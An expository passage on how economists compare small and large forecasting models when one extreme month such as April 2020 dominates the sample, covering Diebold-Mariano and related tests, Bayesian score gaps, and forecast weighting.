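An economist with her own small and large models can check whether the choice of dates changes the ranking by running both models once, over the longest period she can. She saves every monthly error and score with the dates of the forecast and of the outcome, then sums the saved results that fall in each window. If the same model wins across a row of the table below, the choice of dates does not matter for that variable, horizon and measure.

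Each entry is the number of variables in the better model. The entries for unemployment, inflation and the funds rate come from Huber and Marcellino's 3-variable and 15-variable models, and those for industrial production and the shadow rate come from Sznajderska and Haug's 3-variable and 20-variable models. A question mark means that the better model can't be determined from their published averages.

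| Variable | Horizon | Measure | Before 2020 | All months, 2020 included | Without March to June 2020 | After the collapse only | From 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | 1 month | Absolute error | 15 | 3 | ? | ? | ? |
| Unemployment | 1 month | Log score | 15 | 3 | ? | ? | ? |
| Unemployment | 12 months | Absolute error | 15 | 3 | ? | ? | ? |
| Unemployment | 12 months | Log score | 3 | 3 | ? | ? | ? |
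| Inflation | 1 month | Absolute error | 3 | 3 | ? | ? | ? |
| Inflation | 1 month | Log score | 3 | 3 | ? | ? | ? |
| Federal funds rate | 1 month | Absolute error | 3 | 3 | ? | ? | ? |
| Federal funds rate | 1 month | Log score | 3 | 3 | ? | ? | ? |
| Industrial production | 1 month | Squared error | 20 | ? | ? | 3 | ? |
| Industrial production | 1 month | CRPS | tie | ? | ? | 3 | ? |
| Shadow interest rate | 1 month | Squared error | 20 | ? | ? | 3 | ? |
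| Shadow interest rate | 1 month | CRPS | 3 | ? | ? | 3 | ? |

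## Test whether a change in ranking is more than a few extreme months

Even in a comparison across several windows, one month or chance may have decided which model did better in any of them. Economists use significance tests to judge whether a difference in accuracy is larger than chance would produce. The usual test fails when one month dominates the sample, as April 2020 can, and a Bayesian comparison of the same forecasts can lead to the opposite conclusion.

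### The Diebold-Mariano test

Let $d_t$ be the small model's loss in month $t$ minus the large model's, so that a positive value favours the large model. The loss can be the squared error or the log score with its sign reversed. With log scores, the sum of the $d_t$ is the cumulative score difference $D_T$. In 1995 Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed dividing the average difference, $\bar d$, by an estimate of its standard error:

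$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/P}}, \qquad \hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k.$$

Here $P$ is the number of forecasts, $h$ is the horizon, and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between loss differences $k$ months apart. The covariances matter because the errors of six-month forecasts made in neighbouring months reflect many of the same surprises. If the models are equally accurate and $P$ is large, the statistic is approximately standard normal, so it lies beyond ±1.96 about 5 percent of the time.

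With few forecasts, the test rejects too often. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold therefore proposed a correction in 1997:

$$HLN = \sqrt{\frac{P + 1 - 2h + h(h-1)/P}{P}}\; DM.$$

They also replaced the normal critical values with those of a Student-t distribution with $P-1$ degrees of freedom. With 13 forecasts, the correction multiplies the statistic by 0.96 at one month and by 0.58 at six months. The critical value rises to 2.18, so an uncorrected six-month statistic must reach about 3.8 to be significant.

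The estimate $\hat\omega^2$ can also be negative, which leaves the statistic undefined. In simulations of forecasts six steps ahead, *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) found that this happened about 20 percent of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40 percent with eight. The Newey-West estimator, which gives less weight to covariances at longer lags, avoids this problem.

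Both versions of the test assume that the loss difference keeps the same mean, variance and pattern of correlation throughout the sample, and that correlation fades as months get further apart. They also need enough forecasts for the average loss difference to be close to normally distributed. The small-sample correction does not relax the stability assumption.

### What one dominant month does to the test

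Suppose the loss difference between two models is $X$ in one of $P$ months and zero in the rest. The average is $X/P$ and the variance is about $X^2/P$, so the standard error of the average is about $|X|/P$. The test statistic is therefore close to 1 or −1 however large $X$ is. The p-value, the probability of a statistic at least this far from zero when the models are equally accurate, is about 0.32, so the test does not reject equal accuracy at conventional significance levels.

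The same thing happens in the invented example, where the large model's gain averages 0.22 log points in calm months, with a standard deviation of about 1. After 100 calm months, the statistic is about 2.2, and the large model is significantly better. If both models then miss by 2.0 points in one month, the statistic falls to −0.19. It falls to −0.80 if they miss by 4.0 points, and to −0.97 if they miss by 10. The extreme month removes the significant evidence for the large model without producing significant evidence for the small one.

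Iacone, Rossini and Viselli prove the general result in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*. If the shock is small relative to the square root of the number of forecasts, the test works as usual. If the shock is much larger than that, the statistic converges to 1 or −1, even when one model is better by a constant amount at every other date.

Huber and Marcellino's 3-variable model gained about 590 log points on their 15-variable model in the pandemic months. If nearly all of that came from April 2020, a Diebold-Mariano test on the 241 months would give a statistic of about 1 in absolute value, too small to reject equal forecast accuracy.

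The standard test also has trouble when the average loss difference shifts for a longer stretch of the sample. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024) show in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments* that the test treats the shift as noise and rejects equal accuracy too rarely. Their version measures the variance around a local average instead of the overall one. This suits a ranking that changes for years at a time, but a local average can't follow a one-month spike.

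### Tests for an order that changes

Giacomini and Rossi (2010), in *Forecast comparisons in unstable environments*, proposed two tests for this situation. Their fluctuation test computes a version of the Diebold-Mariano statistic in every window of $k$ consecutive forecasts:

$$F_s = \frac{1}{\hat\omega\sqrt{k}} \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{window } s} d_t.$$

The null hypothesis is that the models are equally accurate at every date. To test it, the economist compares the largest absolute value of the test statistic across all windows with a critical value that accounts for testing many windows. At the 5 percent level, the critical value is 3.39 if each window covers a tenth of the sample and 3.01 if it covers three tenths.

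Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, applied the fluctuation test to monthly forecasts of the pound-dollar exchange rate. Over the whole sample, a forecast of no change and a forecast from interest rate differences had almost identical mean squared errors, 0.0245 and 0.0249. The test showed that the interest rate forecast was better in the mid-1980s but not afterwards.

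The test works well for slow changes but poorly for spikes, because $\hat\omega$ is estimated from the whole sample. A single dominant month inflates $\hat\omega$ for every window, so even in windows that contain that month, the statistic can't go much above $\sqrt{P/k}$. This is 3.16 when the window is a tenth of the sample and 1.83 when it is three tenths, both below their critical values.

The one-time reversal test looks for a single large switch. For each candidate date, the economist regresses $d_t$ on a constant and an indicator for the months up to that date, and tests whether both coefficients are zero. The test uses the largest of these statistics, and the date that produced it is the estimate of when the order changed. Candidate dates run only from 15 to 85 percent of the way through the sample. The last candidate in Huber and Marcellino's evaluation sample is therefore in mid-2018,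 so the test could not date a switch to March 2020 unless the sample continued until about mid-2023. In *Improved Tests for Forecast Comparisons in the Presence of Instabilities*, Martins and Perron (2015) suggest applying ordinary structural-change tests to the average loss difference instead.

A significant reversal would still not prove that the economy had changed. Rossi stresses that breaks in a model's coefficients are neither necessary nor sufficient for a change in its forecasting performance. For example, if a variable depends on a predictor with a known, fixed coefficient $\beta$, including that predictor in a model lowers its squared error by about $\beta^2$ times the predictor's variance. This advantage grows when the predictor becomes more volatile, even if no coefficient changes.

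### A test for a short episode

Iacone and colleagues recommend two other tests for episodes of a few months or quarters. One is the S test, which they adapt from work by Donald Andrews and which requires knowing the date of the episode in advance. The economist squares the difference between the loss difference during the episode and its average, then compares the result with the squared deviations at all other dates. If it exceeds 95 percent of them, she rejects the hypothesis that nothing unusual happened. The test needs no normal approximation, but it assumes that the loss difference behaves stably outside the episode.

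The MAX procedure does not require a known date for the change. It signals a change when the largest squared loss difference in a recent monitoring period exceeds the largest in an earlier training period. In a stable sample, this happens with a probability equal to the monitoring period's share of the sample. With 80 quarters of training and 3 of monitoring, the false alarm rate is 3/83, or 3.6 percent.

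They tested these methods on 10,000 simulated samples of 80 quarters, in which the loss difference had a standard deviation of about 1.3 and the largest spikes were sized to imitate the pandemic. The table shows the percentage of samples in which each test rejected its null hypothesis at a nominal level of 5 percent.

| Lasting difference | Extra difference in the episode | Length of episode | Diebold-Mariano | Fluctuation, window of a tenth | Fluctuation, three tenths | S test | MAX |
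|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | None | None | 98 | 55 | 89 | 4 | 5 |
| None | 52 | 1 quarter | 0 | 7 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.65 | 52 | 1 quarter | 12 | 54 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.65 | 52 | 3 quarters | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| None | 2.08 | 3 quarters | 4 | 2 | 2 | 72 | 39 |

The Diebold-Mariano test almost always detects a lasting difference of 0.65, but its detection rate falls to 12 percent with one extreme quarter and to zero with three. The short-window fluctuation test does better with three extreme quarters because they fill much of its eight-quarter window. The S test and MAX detect the extreme episodes every time but miss the lasting difference, because they compare the episode with other quarters rather than comparing the two models over the whole sample.

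Iacone and colleagues then compared the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a naive forecast of zero growth in US nominal GDP. The survey should win easily, because nominal GDP usually grows. From 2000 to 2019, its root mean squared error was 47 percent of the naive forecast's, and the Diebold-Mariano statistic was −5.76, where negative values favour the survey. When they added the first three quarters of 2020, the survey's relative error fell to 40 percent, but its lead no longer looked significant because the statistic shrank to −1.75, below the critical value of 2.25 in absolute value. The fluctuation test still rejected equal accuracy with the short window but no longer with the long one.

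The S test and MAX both identified 2020 as unusual. The S statistic was 7,576, against a critical value of 10.9. One variant did not reject the null hypothesis because it weighted the errors using correlations from the full sample, including 2020, and the extreme quarters distorted that weighting.

They recommend leaving such episodes out of the pooled test and examining them separately. In a comparison of small and large models, this would prevent April 2020 from hiding one model's steady lead in the other months. A significant S test shows only that the episode was unusual. Because the sample contains only one such event, the test can't show whether the same model would forecast better in the next crisis.

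### Six rejections in thirty comparisons

Sznajderska and Haug applied the corrected test to squared errors for three variables, five horizons and two periods. They found a significant difference in 6 of the 30 cases. Five were before the pandemic, for the shadow interest rate at 1, 2, 3 and 6 months and industrial production at 12 months. The 20-variable model had the smaller error in all five. The only significant difference during the pandemic was for the interest rate two months ahead, where the 3-variable model had the smaller error (p = 0.03).

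The neighbouring results are weaker. One month ahead, the large model's interest rate error was four times the small one's, but the p-value was 0.27. Three months ahead, the p-value was 0.36. With 13 forecasts, a single dominant month would give a p-value of about 0.34, so these results are consistent with the large model doing very badly in a few months. If its errors had been about four times as large in every month, the loss difference would have been steady and the test would probably have rejected equal accuracy.

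The published error averages don't help identify the extreme months. For forecasts one month ahead, the small model's root mean squared error and mean absolute error are both 0.196, and the large model's two measures also equal each other. The measures can't be equal if each is calculated across 13 errors of different sizes. Sznajderska and Haug probably computed both measures separately for each forecast origin and then averaged them.

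Even with 13 independent forecasts, a test would detect a difference 80 percent of the time only if the average loss difference were at least about 0.85 standard deviations. The six-month forecasts are far from independent, because only three of them cover periods that do not overlap. The data end in November 2021, which leaves at most seven outcomes for the 12-month forecasts, fewer than the number of months in the horizon. The p-values of about 0.9 and above at that horizon therefore carry almost no information.

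Failing to reject therefore doesn't mean that the models were equally accurate. For the one-month interest rate forecasts, a 95 percent confidence interval for the small model's advantage would run from roughly minus one to three times the estimate, which includes a clear win for the large model. The single rejection also needs caution, because fifteen independent tests of equally accurate models would produce at least one rejection at the 5 percent level more than half the time.

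Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues (2023) had a similar problem in *Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts*, where they split their data on forecasts of American deaths into two samples of only 20 weeks. They used critical values that allow for uncertainty in the estimated variance, which raised the 5 percent threshold from 1.96 to 2.57. Their formula gives 2.66 for 13 forecasts. The higher threshold reduces false rejections but makes a real difference even harder to detect.

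### What a Bayesian makes of a large score gap

A Bayesian treats the cumulative difference as evidence about the two models exactly as specified, including their priors and error distributions, rather than testing whether it is significant. Read as a log Bayes factor, a gap of 590 log points means odds of about $10^{256}$ to 1 in favor of the 3-variable model. The Diebold-Mariano test could give a p-value of 0.32 for the same gap.

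The two methods disagree because they measure uncertainty differently. The test estimates the variability of the loss difference from the data, including the extreme month, so a huge shock also produces a huge standard error. The Bayes factor uses each model's predictive density as given. With normal densities and the whole loss in one month, misses of about 48 and 59 predicted standard deviations mean that both models gave the outcome a probability of practically zero. The odds favor the small model only because its probability was less extremely low.

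Giacomini and Rossi made this point precisely in an earlier paper, *Model Selection and Forecast Comparison in Unstable Environments* (2007). Let $f$ and $g$ be the two models' densities and $q$ the true one. The expected difference in log scores is

$$E[\ln f - \ln g] = E[\ln q - \ln g] - E[\ln q - \ln f].$$

Each term on the right measures how far a model is from the true density. That density cancels out of the difference, so a large gap shows which model is closer to it but not how close either one is.

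A Bayesian can check this by adding models with fatter tails. Suppose the same outcome lies 48 scale units from the centre of the small model's density and 59 from the centre of the large model's, and both densities are Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom. The penalties are then about 18 and 20 log points, instead of about 1,140 and 1,730 with normal errors. After allowing for the large model's narrower density, the small model leads by only about 1 log point. A fat-tailed small model would beat the normal small model by roughly 1,100 log points, almost twice the gap between the small and large normal models. The outcome would then be overwhelming evidence against normal errors but would provide almost no evidence about how many variables to include.

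### Choose one model, switch or weight them

*Forecast Evaluation Tests* (Smetanina, 2018) distinguishes between ranking models by their average past performance and estimating which is more likely to do better next period. The two can differ because a single month that is unlikely to recur soon can give a model the better average.

In the invented example, the large model loses as much accuracy relative to the small model in one extreme month as it gains in about 125 calm ones, so the small model is more accurate on average only if extreme months come more often than about once every ten years. The US unemployment series begins in 1948 and contains one month like April 2020. This favours the large model, unless the forecaster expects crises to become more common or cares especially about accuracy during them.

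Switching to whichever model has the higher total score works badly here. The forecaster uses the large model through the extreme month, takes the full loss, and then uses the small model for the next 25 calm months, even though the large model forecasts better in those months.

Weighting the models avoids an all-or-nothing choice only if the weights stay moderate. Bayesian model averaging starts from prior odds and updates them with the scores. From even odds, the weight on the large model is

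$$w_T = \frac{e^{D_T}}{1 + e^{D_T}}.$$

After 100 calm months, $D_T$ is 22.3 and the large model has practically all the weight. After the extreme month, $D_T$ is −5.6 and the large model's weight is 0.4 percent. The table compares this rule with others.

| Weighting rule | Weight on the large model after 100 calm months | After the extreme month |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 50% | 50% |
| Total log score | over 99.99% | 0.4% |
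| Log scores discounted by 5% a month | 98.8% | under 0.01% |
| One tenth of the total log score | 90% | 36% |
| Total log score, Student-t densities | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Discounting old scores, a common way to adapt to change, makes the problem worse. It shrinks the large model's accumulated lead, which gives the extreme month more influence, and the two weights become equal again only after about 36 calm months. Dividing the scores by ten keeps both models in use, but the choice of ten is arbitrary. Student-t densities almost remove the effect of the extreme month, but the resulting weights are just as one-sided and can still move quickly if the models differ in many months.

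In this example, an equal mix of the two densities scores at most 0.11 log points a month lower on average than the large model alone in calm months. In the extreme month, it scores 27.2 log points higher.

The forecaster can also choose the weights that would have given the mixture itself the best past score, as Geweke and Amisano do with their prediction pools. One extreme month then has much less influence, because cutting the small model's share from 50 to 5 percent lowers the mixture's score for that month by only 2.3 points. The large model's gains in the calm months can still give it a large weight.

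Simple averages of forecasts are hard to beat. Rossi's survey reports that forecast combinations are consistently among the best methods for many economic variables, and that equal weights do well for density forecasts. Coroneo and colleagues explain that combining forecasts helps most when the ranking of individual forecasts is unstable, and that estimated weights often do no better than equal ones. In their data, equal-weighted averages were among the best forecasts of deaths three and four weeks ahead. The averages' lead over a simple benchmark was significant from June to October 2020 but not over the following 20 weeks.
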